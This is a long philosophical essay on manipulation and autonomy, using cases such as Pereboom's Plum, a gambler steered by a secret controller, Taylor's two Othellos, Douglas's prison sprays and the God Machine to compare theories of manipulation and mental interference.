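Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017) give a soft-line reply based on James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation. Roughly, on this theory, one thing causes another if changing the first while holding other things fixed would change the second. Some causal relations are more robust than others, in that they still hold when circumstances vary. The gambler's bet depends on her state of mind and on what the secret controller wants. She still bets if we vary her mood, budget and precautions, as long as he wants her to, but she stops if we vary what he wants. His intention is the more robust cause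 of the bet, so Deery and Nahmias conclude that he, rather than she, is its source.

Even without a controller, the bet in a deterministic world has causes from before her birth, but none of them would adjust to make sure it happens. If her train had been late or her grandmother had married someone else, she might never have made the bet. Of all its causes, her own decision is the most reliably connected to it. This makes Dennett's point about correcting course more precise, and it explains why her precautions work against the illness but fail against the controller.

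Diana is a harder case for the account because she acts only once, thirty years in advance. She is closer to the gunner than to the drone pilot. If Ernie had caught measles, contrary to her calculations, her plan might have failed. A defender can answer that she would have foreseen the measles and built a different zygote. How robust a cause she is therefore depends on whether we hold her design fixed as we vary the circumstances or allow her to revise it, and Mele's story doesn't specify which. Other philosophers, as Buckareff notes, rely instead on the fact that Ernie carries out a plan of Diana's, whereas nature has no plan for him.

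Buckareff's own, more radical reply is that Plum in Case 1 does not act intentionally at all. He starts from the causal theory of action, on which an activity is an intentional action only if suitable mental states cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson's example of the wrong way is a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope. The climber knows that loosening his grip would do it, and the thought so unnerves him that he loses his grip. His belief and desire caused the fall, but he did not drop the man on purpose.

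In a second example, by Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist reads someone's intentions from his brain and produces the motor impulses needed to carry them out. The person's arm moves just as he intends, but the neurophysiologist decides whether it moves, so the causal chain from intention to movement passes through a second agent's decision. John Bishop calls such chains "heteromesial". Buckareff thinks Case 1 contains one, because Plum sets out to make up his mind and the neuroscientists intervene to guarantee how he makes it up. Ordinary deterministic causes don't pass through anyone else's intentions, so they leave Plum's agency intact.

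The second agent need not be present when the intervention happens. Buckareff argues that if a surgeon implants a device that intervenes according to the surgeon's intentions, the effect on the victim's agency is the same as if the surgeon intervened himself, because the device implements those intentions by proxy. This seems right, since a secret controller would not become harmless by automating his interventions and leaving.

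The comparison with Peacocke's example is less convincing. The neurophysiologist intervenes between an intention and a movement, whereas Plum's neuroscientists press the button before he begins to reason. Plum then does the reasoning, and he could have reached a different conclusion if he had had other reasons. The gambler likewise compares the odds, picks a horse and types in her stake. It would be strange to say she does none of this intentionally, and we can deny that she is governing herself without claiming that. Buckareff also confines his argument to direct manipulation, so Pereboom could drop Case 1 and begin with Case 2, in which Plum is programmed, although he would then start from a less certain verdict.

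### Accepting that Plum is responsible

McKenna takes the hard line that if Plum meets every condition compatibilists set, he is free and responsible, even in Case 1. To make this easier to accept, McKenna starts from Case 4 and works back. People who aren't already convinced that determinism excludes responsibility will not find it obvious that the ordinary murderer in Case 4 is blameless. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, they shouldn't be so sure that Plum is blameless in Case 1 either. The series shows only that all four cases should get the same verdict, which both sides can use in their arguments.

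Pereboom thinks Plum clearly doesn't deserve blame in Case 1, and reports that many people agree when surveyed, though he acknowledges that some philosophers don't. Intuitions about a man with a radio-controlled brain may not be very reliable, but McKenna's strategy also relies on intuitions, or at least on our not having strong ones about Case 4.

Even if McKenna is right about blame, Plum may not have been governing himself. A soldier who obeys a criminal order is answerable for what he did, although his officer made the decision, and perhaps Plum is answerable in a similar way.

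### Intention and damage

The neuroscientists have a plan for Plum and also interfere with his reasoning, and either could explain why people excuse him. We can separate the two explanations by varying the gambler's situation.

| | Her self-control is impaired | Her self-control is unimpaired |
|---|---|---|
| Someone intends her to bet | The secret controller weakens her resolve | A bookmaker's manager learns when her wages arrive and rings at that moment with a truthful offer |
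| Nobody intends her to bet | An illness weakens her resolve by the same amount | She happens to pass a betting shop on payday |

The illness reduces her autonomy, even though nobody intended it to, because she has lost some of the self-control that the competency conditions require. A person can therefore lose autonomy without a second agent being involved.

The manager's call is harder to judge. His offer is true, she can hang up, and her mind works as well as it does when she walks past the shop. One such call barely reduces her autonomy, if at all. But unlike the shop, the manager can try again at a better moment. If he records what she says when she refuses and adjusts his approach to it, her situation begins to resemble the one with the secret controller, even though he never impairs her self-control.

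Someone who intends her to place the bet and impairs her resolve may impair it no more than the illness would. But when she tries to recover, the controller can undo whatever she learns, whereas she could learn to manage a weakness that stayed fixed.

Judgements of blame are a poor guide here for two reasons. First, people may excuse a victim because they have found somebody else to blame, as though there were a fixed amount of blame to share out, but two burglars can both be fully guilty of the same burglary. Second, people may imagine more damage than a story describes. They may picture Plum as a kind of robot after the button is pressed, although Pereboom says that Plum still weighs reasons and could have responded to different ones. Either mistake would make the manipulator's intention seem more important than it is. A fair comparison keeps the impairment equal and asks whether the gambler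 governs herself, not whether she is guilty.

Even then, being steered by someone who responds to resistance can't be objectionable in itself, because the therapist does this too. When her patient avoids talking about the Friday bets, she notices and tries another approach. If the secret controller's responsiveness makes him worse than an illness, that must be because of something else, such as his aims or the patient's lack of consent.

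### Taylor's theory

James Stacey Taylor gives the second agent a much larger role. He regards autonomy as a political notion, concerned with how other people affect one's decisions, and contrasts it with the metaphysical questions about the self that interested Frankfurt. Dworkin (2009), in *Practical Autonomy and Bioethics*, a review of Taylor's book of the same name, quotes his "Threshold condition". A person makes a decision autonomously only if one of the following is true:

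- No other agent has affected the information she relies on with the aim of leading her to a particular decision.
- Another agent has done so, but she is aware of how.
- Another agent has done so without her being aware of it, but she does not make the decision that the agent intended.

Taylor's main example is Shakespeare's Iago, who controls what Othello hears in order to control what he does. Othello meets none of the alternatives, because he relies on information that Iago has arranged, doesn't know it, and decides as Iago wants. *Understanding the Relationship Between Autonomy and Informed Consent* (White, 2013) describes how Taylor compares him with "Pseudo-Othello", who hears exactly the same things from a guileless Iago who believes them. Pseudo-Othello has the same information and makes the same decision. Taylor holds that Othello has lost autonomy because Iago directs his decision,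 whereas Pseudo-Othello merely lacks information.

The exception for people who know what is going on is somewhat plausible. Dennett says something similar about the victims of meddling neurosurgeons, who would no longer be under the surgeons' control if they knew about the tampering. If somebody had told Othello about the plot, he could have discounted the evidence. But knowledge doesn't always help, because the gambler might know exactly why her resolve was fading and still be unable to stop it. The Threshold condition deals only with information, so it doesn't cover this kind of influence. Its underlying idea, that the decision should come from her rather than from someone else, would have to extend to the secret controller's other methods.

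The exception for plans that fail is odder. Suppose Iago wants Othello to kill Desdemona, and Othello believes every lie but decides to send her back to her father instead. Othello now meets the condition, because he hasn't done what Iago intended. This makes sense if the only issue is whether somebody else succeeded in directing the decision. But Othello is just as deceived as before, and it is surprising that his autonomy should depend on which outcome Iago wanted.

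Dworkin complains that the theory does little to clarify the medical questions it was meant to clarify. For example, Taylor concludes in one chapter that informed consent does not rest on autonomy, although autonomy's instrumental value can be part of the case for it. In Dworkin's view, an account of autonomy should define an ideal that helps with some set of problems, and Taylor's account fails by its own standard. This is a fair criticism of the book's ambitions, but the comparison between the two Othellos still needs an answer.

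### Misinformation that nobody intended

The obvious objection to Taylor's theory is that a person who decides based on false information may lose autonomy however the information came to be false. This matters in practice because medical ethicists usually say that doctors must inform patients out of respect for their autonomy. On Taylor's view, a doctor who carelessly forgets to mention a risk doesn't undermine her patient's autonomy, because she isn't trying to control anyone. The duty to inform must then have some other basis, and in a 2004 paper Taylor suggested wellbeing.

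White replies that governing one's life is like steering a ship, and Iago has seized the helm. If instead you are at the helm in dangerous waters, someone who withholds a map perhaps doesn't undermine your autonomy, but he would certainly enhance it by giving you the map. White argues that doctors may have a duty to enhance autonomy that people in general do not have, because patients depend on their doctors for knowledge they can't easily get or check.

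Taylor answered that if information enhances autonomy, autonomy becomes a "success concept", so that a decision is autonomous only if it gets the person what she wanted. White agrees that this would be absurd but denies that it follows. She follows Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp in suggesting that an autonomous decision requires understanding only the consequences that a reasonable person could foresee. A patient in chronic pain might know that an operation carries a 10 percent risk of serious complications from the anaesthetic and a 30 percent chance of failure, and decide to go ahead. If the operation fails, her decision was still autonomous because she understood the risks beforehand, so White's argument seems stronger than Taylor's.

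Taylor's later defence, *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* (2024), begins with an example that favours his opponents. Courtney refuses to store anything that once belonged to a dictator. Candace asks her to look after some antique skis that were Stalin's. In one version Candace knows this and hides it, and in another neither of them knows. Courtney has the same thoughts in both versions. If she lacks autonomy when Candace deceives her, it seems she must also lack it when neither of them knows.

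Taylor resists this conclusion with the case of a patient who refuses any drug with sexual side effects. His doctor prescribes one for his high blood pressure. In the first version, the doctor knows about these side effects and lies because she wants him to take the drug. In the second, she believes it doesn't have them. In the third, she knows the truth but gives him a list, compiled by someone else, that accidentally leaves them out. She is too lazy to correct it and doesn't care whether he takes the drug. The patient believes the same thing and takes the same pill in each version, but Taylor thinks that only the liar takes over his decision. If he asked about sexual side effects, the liar would lie again, whereas the lazy doctor would tell him the truth.

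This resembles Dennett's account of control. The liar adjusts when her patient's question threatens her plan, whereas the lazy doctor's patient can correct his mistake by asking. On this view, another person's intention matters partly because it makes a false belief harder to get rid of. But the difference is one of degree, and a patient whom nobody is trying to direct doesn't always find it easier to discover the truth. If the sincere doctor is wrong and her colleagues share the error, her patient may ask everyone in the hospital and still not find out.

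Taylor also argues that false beliefs alone can't compromise autonomy because too many obviously autonomous people have them. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they believe the Bible forbids them, and Catholics accept transfusions because they believe it doesn't. At least one group is mistaken, yet members of both can decide for themselves. Or suppose someone agrees to date Jill without knowing that Jack, whom he would have preferred, is available. If ignorance of any decisive fact destroyed autonomy, his decision would not be autonomous, and neither would most choices between several options. These examples refute the claim that every mistake about a decisive matter removes autonomy, but they don't show that no mistake reduces it.

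Taylor relies for that stronger conclusion on the example of Seamus, a Scot who learned about American animals from Disney cartoons and believes that raccoons are a few inches long. When he meets a normal one, he calls the police to report a monster. The size of raccoons makes his belief false, but Taylor argues that it has no bearing on whether Seamus directs himself, because that is a question about Seamus. Facts about another person's mind can be relevant, but only if that person's thoughts concern Seamus's mental states, as the lying doctor's thoughts concern her patient's beliefs.

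It isn't clear why we should accept this restriction. Someone steering by a wrong chart is still directing the ship, so Taylor is right about who is steering. But he is also failing to take the ship where he means it to go, largely because of where the rocks are. White argues that self-government also involves being able to steer towards something.

Taylor accepts that mistakes can wrong people, but he says they undermine consent rather than autonomy. A woman whose religion forbids anyone to cut human skin agrees to a lung biopsy, thinking the doctor will only put a tube down her throat. According to Taylor, she autonomously attempts to consent, but she does not consent to the incision. Conversely, if Jenny tricks a man into thinking Jack is unavailable, the man's agreement to date Jill is genuine consent, but he doesn't give it autonomously. Taylor therefore wants patients to give autonomous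 consent, which requires that they know enough and that nobody has manipulated them into agreeing.

In the biopsy case, the dispute is partly about words. White can say the woman needed more information to exercise her autonomy well, and Taylor can say she needed it to consent, but both will want the doctor to explain what a biopsy is.

When nobody is asking for consent, the dispute is about more than words. Suppose the gambler wants to lose no more than £500 a year. Because of a programming error, her betting app shows that she has lost £200 when she has really lost £2,000, so she keeps gambling as before. On Taylor's view, the error does not affect her autonomy. But she is trying to follow her own rule, and the error stops her. If autonomy is governing one's life by one's own values, she has less of it than she would with the right figure. If the firm had instead falsified the figure, and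 given her a new excuse whenever she compared it with her bank statement, she would have even less autonomy, because checking would no longer help her.

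## What access to someone's mind makes possible

Reading access to someone's mind reveals things such as her fears, habits and plans. A betting firm needs this access to have an excuse ready whenever the gambler doubts its figures. It has to know when she is checking them, and it helps to know which excuses she tends to believe. Writing access makes it possible to change her mind's contents, such as her beliefs, desires or moods.

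Stories about mind control usually involve both knowing someone's mind and changing it. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, retells Mele's story of a dean who wants an academic called Beth to work harder. He hires psychologists who find out what motivates her, then brainwash her into having the values of a very productive scholar. But either kind of access can occur without the other. A receptionist who types up a therapist's notes may know a patient's secrets and never speak to her. In an example from Douglas, in *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, a well-meaning barista slips a hunger-suppressing drug into a dieter's coffee, which changes what she wants, though he knows hardly anything about her.

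### How reading sharpens ordinary influence

Writing to a mind can be ordinary. Telling someone that it is raining usually changes what she believes. Reading a mind helps a person choose what to say and when. In an example of Eric Cave's that Gorin uses, a man has grudgingly agreed to go to the theatre. On the way, he says something that triggers his companion's compulsion to check the stove, so she turns back and they miss the play. A stranger could have said the same words but, not knowing about her compulsion, would have had no reason to.

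Gorin also describes a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient, Ms Jackson, wants every treatment available. The doctor thinks one expensive treatment would be wasted on her because she probably has less than six months to live, and he has already decided not to provide it. Instead of telling her that 90 percent of patients survive the treatment, he tells her that 10 percent do not, and she decides against it. Unlike the man on his way to the theatre, who uses something he knows about one person, the doctor relies on a bias that most people share.

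Suppose a bookmaker sends the gambler one truthful offer a week. She has one bad evening each week, when an offer has a 40 percent chance of getting her to bet, compared with 2 percent on other evenings. An offer sent on a random evening works about 7 percent of the time. If the bookmaker can tell which evening is the bad one and sends the same offer then, it is more than five times as likely to work. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, suggest that real-time profiling online may strengthen manipulators' influence, though they don't measure by how much.

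Reading someone's mind also gives a controller the feedback to adjust their methods. But the gambler's sister can use the same knowledge to invite her to supper on the bad evening. Someone who read the gambler's thoughts without acting on them would invade her privacy but not change how she ran her life, at least until she found out and began to guard what she thought.

### What counts as manipulation

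Whether the well-timed offer is manipulation depends on which theory of manipulation is right. The theories differ on this case and three others. In one, the secret controller weakens the gambler's resolve without her noticing. In another, an account manager persuades her that she is more likely to win than she is. In the third, her brother nags her until she agrees to come to the betting shop.

In the remaining case, which is Gorin's, Candidate Green is running for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but she can't win if she makes that her central promise. She learns from polling experts which policies voters like, adopts them whether or not she agrees, and argues for them so persuasively that she wins. She then pushes ahead with environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she manipulated the voters, even if we suppose that the popular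 policies were the right ones and her arguments therefore gave people good reasons to support them.

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits the secret controller well. Taken literally, it misses the other cases, because the gambler thinks about what the manager and her brother tell her, and the voters follow Green's arguments. If any non-rational influence counts as bypassing, the theory covers too much. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation points out that it would then include dressing up for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

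Gorin considers whether manipulators might "subvert" reason without bypassing it, and finds a counterexample to each version of the idea:

- Manipulators might produce mental states that stop reason from working properly. Ms Jackson's doctor didn't do this, since he exploited a bias she already had.
- They might stop reason from serving the person's own aims and values. But suppose a man who stands to inherit from his cousin gives him the best arguments against God's existence, knowing that the cousin thinks life without God is not worth living. The cousin reasons correctly from his own beliefs and ends his life.
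- They might stop reason from guiding people towards what they really have reason to do. Green's voters had good reasons for voting as they did.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This covers the secret controller, and the manager if his exaggerations are hard to detect. It doesn't cover the brother, because the gambler knows exactly what the brother is doing. Radim Belohrad instead holds that the manipulator hides his intention. That covers Green, who conceals why she chose her platform, but not the brother, whose nagging and intention are both obvious.

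Noggle proposed a trickery theory in 1996. On this view, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them, for example by giving her a false belief or making her feel guilty when she has done nothing wrong. The norms are those the manipulator himself accepts, so a man who sincerely passes on bad advice is not manipulating anyone. The manager clearly uses trickery, but nagging doesn't seem to involve any.

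Pressure theories can easily classify nagging as manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, and give the example of a patient who takes a drug mainly because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. Most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation, so the other cases don't refute them. Joel Rudinow adds that pressure is manipulative only if it plays on a supposed weakness of the target. The brother would then have to rely on a belief about his sister, perhaps that she can't bear an argument. On Rudinow's view, this form of manipulation therefore requires the manipulator to read the other person, or at least to guess.

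In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle tries to cover both trickery and pressure with his Mistake Account, which treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty mental state, as before, or an akratic choice, one against the person's better judgement. If the gambler thinks she should stay at home but goes out because her brother won't stop nagging, her choice is akratic. But she might sensibly judge that an hour in the shop is worth it for some peace, and then she has made no mistake. Klenk uses a similar case against the trickery theory in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. Carola's husband, a terrible cook, tells her that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Eating it may well be the best thing she can do, yet he has surely manipulated her.

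Klenk himself thinks manipulators are negligent. They want to influence someone, but revealing reasons to that person is not why they choose their method. The brother nags because nagging works, and would do so whether or not it gave his sister any reason to come. Green's arguments happen to be good, but she chooses them only because they win votes.

| Theory | Controller weakens her resolve | Manager exaggerates her chances | Brother nags | Green argues for popular policies |
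|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (strict) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | Yes, if hard to detect | No | Only if a hidden intention is enough |
| Trickery | Yes, if a weakened resolve counts as faulty | Yes | No | Only if she misleads voters about her priorities |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mistake Account | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she acts against her own judgement | Only if she misleads voters about her priorities |
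| Negligence about reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Klenk's theory survives Gorin's counterexample most easily. The trickery theory and the Mistake Account might survive it too, since Green's voters presumably believe that she cares most about the policies she campaigned on. Klenk anticipates a similar reply and objects that it is circular, because if the voters' fault is that they acted on an insincere influence, manipulation becomes the attempt to make people break a norm against being manipulated. But the trickery theorist can avoid this circularity by saying that the voters have an ordinary false belief about a candidate's priorities, which matters when choosing a president.

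Klenk's theory also seems to count too much as manipulation. A car dealer who quotes accurate safety figures only because they help him sell cars is negligent in Klenk's sense, although most customers would be glad to have the figures.

The theories can also disagree about whether someone is a manipulator while agreeing about whether anyone has lost autonomy. Jongepier and Klenk discuss another of Gorin's politicians, who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it herself. If she keeps her promises, her voters govern themselves as well as they would have if a sincere candidate had given the same speeches. She has used them, but they got the policies they wanted, and they wanted them for the reasons she gave. Green's voters have a better complaint, because they also got policies they opposed. So even if Klenk is right about what manipulation is, we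 still have to ask in each case what it did to the person's ability to run her life.

A minority of philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will fit every case. Shlomo Cohen (2025) treats it as a matter of degree, depending on how far an influence has features such as getting into someone's head and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Both features require some access to the person's mind, but Cohen doesn't think any one feature is necessary.

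### The brain, words and surroundings

Manipulators usually rely on words or gestures. A drug or an electric current can change someone's mood without telling or showing her anything, and many people find that more disturbing. The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel think the law should take the difference seriously. They find it puzzling that the law forbids tampering with people's brains mainly to protect their bodies, when the most important effects are on their minds. According to Douglas and Forsberg (2021), Bublitz and Merkel propose a right to mental self-determination, which would include freedom from severe mental interference by the state or anyone else.

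Bublitz and Merkel tentatively define an indirect intervention as one that people perceive through their senses and process psychologically. A direct intervention reaches the brain by another route. They argue that the law should usually treat indirect interventions more leniently because people often have a legally protected interest in making them. A shopkeeper may decorate her shop as she likes, even if she wants to affect her customers' minds, so the law has to balance her freedom against theirs. Someone who secretly sprays another person with the hormone oxytocin, or holds a magnetic coil over their head, is not normally exercising any such freedom.

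This is a good reason for the law to treat the two differently, but it concerns the freedom of the person who exerts the influence. It doesn't show that the person affected loses more autonomy when the influence is direct. The customer might spend just as much because of the shop's lighting as because of a spray.

Neil Levy's parity principle puts the burden of proof on those who think brain interventions are special. In its more modest form, the principle is that changing someone's surroundings is ethically on a par with changing her brain, other things being equal, to the extent that our reasons for objecting to the brain change also apply to the change in surroundings. Some interventions can still be less acceptable than others, because using the principle means identifying what is wrong with a brain intervention and then checking whether a change to someone's surroundings has the same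 fault.

Some brain interventions might improve people's reasoning. *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle* distinguishes biotechnologies that would help people understand morally relevant information from more controversial ones that would act directly on their emotions and motives. A pill that helped the gambler grasp the odds would alter her brain but make her better able to judge whether to bet.

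Douglas tests the supposed difference with three imaginary prisons. In the first, the superintendent announces that she will reduce violence by having a visible, odourless drug sprayed into the corridors. The drug dampens extreme aggressive impulses and has no side effects. In the second, the superintendent uses a similar spray to stop prisoners from spreading a virus. Both sprays enter the prisoners' bodies without their consent, but Douglas expects most people to object more to the calming spray, which suggests that they object to its effect on the mind as well as its entry into the body. In the third, the superintendent paints the corridors a soothing green, which reduces violence as much as the calming spray does, and for as long. The green walls seem harmless to many people, including Douglas.

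He then looks for something wrong with the spray's effect on the mind that isn't also wrong with the paint's, and considers several candidates.

One explanation of the objection to the spray is that the superintendent is entitled to choose the colour of her walls but not the chemistry of prisoners' brains. Douglas replies that if this is because prisoners own their bodies, the objection is about bodies after all. If it is because of how the spray affects their minds, we need to know what is wrong with affecting them that way, since she is allowed to make them less aggressive by other means, such as literature classes that inspire empathy for victims. Once we know what is wrong with the spray's method, we can explain the objection without appealing to what she is entitled to control.

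Another candidate is that the spray changes prisoners' motives without engaging their reason. Robert Sparrow argues that education respects people as equals because the teacher must be able to justify what she teaches and may have to change her own mind, whereas someone who alters others biologically treats them as objects. The literature class does seem better than the spray on this count. But the green walls don't give prisoners a reason to be calm either, since Douglas assumes that the colour works by a brute subconscious process. He adds that the spray may make it easier for violent prisoners to reason, because strong impulses no longer get in the way.

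Douglas thinks the most promising difference is that the paint works through perception and the spray doesn't. This doesn't seem to make the paint's influence easier to monitor, since prisoners can see both the walls and the spray but can't observe how either calms them. It doesn't seem to make the influence easier to resist either. Prisoners could avoid the colour only by keeping their eyes shut, much as they could avoid the drug only by wearing a gas mask, and someone who looks at a green wall can't decide not to see green.

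Douglas addresses this argument only to people who find the walls harmless, and he admits that it might lead them to reconsider. A prisoner could reasonably say that he minds the paint too, now that he knows what it is for. Either way, it is hard to see why the spray would leave the prisoners less autonomous than the paint, since both have the same effects in Douglas's example.

Outside such examples, direct interventions and influences from a person's surroundings often have unequal effects. People spend their lives among colours, music and sales talk, and learn to discount some of it. The gambler may notice that she bets more in a noisy bar, and start meeting her friends somewhere else. She has no such practice in noticing the effects of a drug. A chemical or an electrode might also produce changes that no paint could. These are good reasons to be more wary of direct interventions as a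 group, but they concern how strong an influence is and how easily people can detect it, rather than whether it is direct. A weak drug that someone knows about could threaten her autonomy less than a casino designed to keep her playing.

In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas (2026) argues that people have a right against mental interference like their right against bodily interference, partly because owning oneself includes owning one's mind. The right protects people from some changes to their mental states caused by processes that don't respond to the reasons for and against those changes. The change must also be significant, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026). Brain interventions without consent are the most obvious violations, but Douglas also includes subliminal images and "loot boxes", the packages of random prizes that players buy in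 some computer games and that can condition them to keep buying.

This standard fits the gambler's situation better than a distinction between the brain and its surroundings. A loot box reaches the player through the eyes, but it can build up a desire to keep playing whether or not playing is worth the money. The standard is also close to what most people mean by bypassing reason. It can't be a complete account of manipulation, because Green's arguments did appeal to reasons. But it identifies a way of changing minds that threatens autonomy more clearly than Green's does.

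### Access on its own

Extensive access to someone's mind is neither enough for manipulation nor necessary for it. A trusted friend of the gambler knows what she is ashamed of and which memories upset her, and he can usually cheer her up or talk her out of a plan, but this doesn't mean that he manipulates her. A company that puts the same advertisement on every bus knows almost nothing about any particular passenger, but it may still manipulate some passengers if the advertisement shows wealthy, laughing people betting.

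To see what access contributes, we can imagine giving the friend and the advertiser more of it and changing nothing else, since they also differ in their aims and in whether the gambler welcomes their influence. If the gambler lets her friend read her diary, he can comfort her more effectively and could also hurt her more, but he still doesn't manipulate her. If the advertiser learns what she tells herself after losing, it can word its messages to match. Access makes both more powerful but doesn't determine how they use their power.

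Access also makes influence easier to hide. Someone who knows what the gambler already believes can avoid claims she would question. With writing access, he may not need to make any claims. When the manager exaggerates her chances, she can look up the odds, but if someone makes her feel lucky, she has nothing to look up and will probably take the feeling for her own. This influence can be open, as when Douglas's superintendent announces her spray and the prisoners can see it. But someone who kept it secret would be much harder to catch than someone who lied.

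Power and concealment may not explain everything that is wrong with using access to someone's mind. Suppose the friend secretly puts a harmless drug in the gambler's tea that makes her cheerful for one evening. He never does it again, and she does nothing that evening that she wouldn't have done anyway. He has still wronged her, and Douglas's right explains why. Without asking, he changed her mood by a process that took no account of whether she had reason to be cheerful. If she had asked for the drug, as Deckard chose the settings on his mood organ, she would have no such complaint. The wrong therefore depends on the missing consent as well as the method, and it can occur even when her autonomy is hardly affected. A bookmaker who knew her mind equally well could reduce her control over her life far more, even if he told her only the truth.

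## Whose plans are served: opposed, shared and benevolent aims

A friend who can always cheer the gambler up may know the same things about her as a bookmaker who can time his offers perfectly. The obvious difference is that the bookmaker wants her to bet, while she wants to stop. But she has other aims too, and someone who works against one of them may be helping her with another.

### What a controller's plan can oppose

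A controller's plan can conflict with a person's passing desires, settled plans, values or interests. The gambler's passing desire is to bet at nine o'clock on Friday, but her settled plan is to give up betting. Her values include paying her debts and being loyal to her family. Her interests are whatever makes her life go well, such as sleep and savings, whether or not she thinks about them.

The blocker opposes her desire on Friday and serves her plans, values and interests, but those three can conflict. Suppose that a year ago, before she decided to stop, she planned to bet every day until she had won back £3,000 she owed her sister. A friend who hid her bank card would have thwarted that plan but served the value behind it, because she was far more likely to lose money than to win it. Or suppose she stops betting, as she now plans, because a cousin has taught her to despise gamblers. Her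 father is a gambler, and she comes to despise him too. The cousin has helped her plan but damaged her loyalty to her father, which mattered more to her than the money. She might also decide to give everything she saves to a donkey sanctuary and leave herself nothing for the dentist. Someone who helps her do this serves her desires, plans and values but acts against her interests.

Opposing a passing desire threatens her autonomy least, and opposing an interest she knowingly sacrifices mainly threatens her welfare. Plans and values are harder to rank. The friend who hid her card decided for her that repaying her sister mattered more than how she had chosen to do it. He may have been right, but almost any interference serves some value a person holds, so a controller who claims to serve her deeper values needs a better defence than having served one of her values.

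### The secret helper

Suppose someone with the secret controller's powers wants the gambler to stop betting. Whenever her resolve weakens, he strengthens it. She doesn't know he exists, and after six months without a bet she is proud of herself.

In some ways she governs herself better than before, because she acts on the desire she endorses and keeps her resolutions. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to the philosopher John Harris about changing people's motives biologically, distinguishes two interventions. One gives someone a powerful desire to donate to charity, which might be a brute desire that restricts the freedom of their true self. The other reduces their temptation to act against their own sincere judgements. The secret helper does the second. If he had instead given her such a horror of betting shops that she couldn't use the cash machine next door, he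 would have served the same plan more crudely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation discusses a similar case. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, and most people would probably say he was right to do it. Yet it would have been better to help her honestly, which suggests that the manipulation was still wrong to some extent. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy can deny that this manipulation was wrong at all, or say that it reduced Tonya's autonomy for a short time but increased it overall. The second reply won't satisfy people who think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to give her more of it later.

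Massimo Renzo thinks instead that manipulation is wrong because the manipulator uses the victim's ability to respond to reasons as a means to the manipulator's own ends. He thinks this applies even to Irving, who is serving Tonya's goal, because Irving still imposes on her the end of achieving it and doesn't leave her free to decide whether to pursue it.

Whether this is fair depends on what the helper would do if the gambler changed her mind. Suppose one helper wants her to stop because she has decided to, and another because he hates gambling. For six months they do exactly the same things. Then she thinks it over and decides that a £2 bet in the office sweepstake would be harmless. The first helper leaves her alone, but the second makes the idea repellent to her. The second helper never shared her plan; he was steering her all along towards his own, which happened to match hers. So a controller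 can be governing a person in her place even when his aims don't conflict with her current ones.

Renzo's charge is less convincing against the first helper, because his aims would change with the gambler's. But he still chose the method and kept it secret, so she now thinks she has more willpower than she does. She might cancel her therapy, remove the blocker or take a job in a racecourse bar, and if the helper then lost interest, she would be in more danger than when she started. A patient who knows she depends on help can plan for that. The helper might have avoided the problem by asking her beforehand for permission to overrule her on bad evenings.

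### The controller who waits

In Frankfurt's 1969 example of a controller who never has to intervene, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will intervene only if Jones is clearly going to decide against it. He might use a threat, a potion or direct interference with Jones's brain. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wants. Frankfurt argued that although Jones could not have done otherwise, he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black.

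David Widerker, Carl Ginet and Robert Kane object that Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, then earlier events determined what Jones would do, and those who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. This is a serious problem for Frankfurt's use of the example in the free will debate, but it matters less here, because people can ask whether Jones was governing himself without first settling whether determinism is true.

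Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, use a kinder version. You weigh the reasons and decide to do the right thing. Unknown to you, your brain contains a "freaky mechanism" that would have forced you to make the same decision if you had been about to decide to do wrong. The mechanism stayed idle, so they think you deserve as much praise as anyone else who made the same decision for the same reasons.

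Harris compares this to sitting in a room that you don't know is locked, where you are certainly not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu answer that you still stay freely, because the lock plays no part in your thinking. They add a version in which you don't know whether the door is locked and could easily check, but don't bother because you want to stay anyway. You freely choose not to check, and it would be odd if whether you were staying freely depended on whether the door was locked.

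This is persuasive for a single decision, but people also govern their lives over time. Suppose a standby controller wants the gambler to bet every Friday for a year. Every Friday she decides to bet for her own reasons, so he does nothing. By Persson and Savulescu's reasoning, each bet is fully hers. But if she had decided in March to stop, he would have made her carry on. Nobody else caused anything she did that year, yet she couldn't have stopped, and she would have discovered this only if she had tried. She therefore lacked the ability to change course, which is part of running one's own life.

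### The God Machine

*Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) describes a machine similar to the standby controller but on a much larger scale. The God Machine is an imaginary computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. It intervenes only to prevent grossly immoral acts such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit such an act, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It does not prevent lesser wrongs such as petty theft, because its inventors think interference with freedom is bad in itself and is justified only when it prevents a greater evil.

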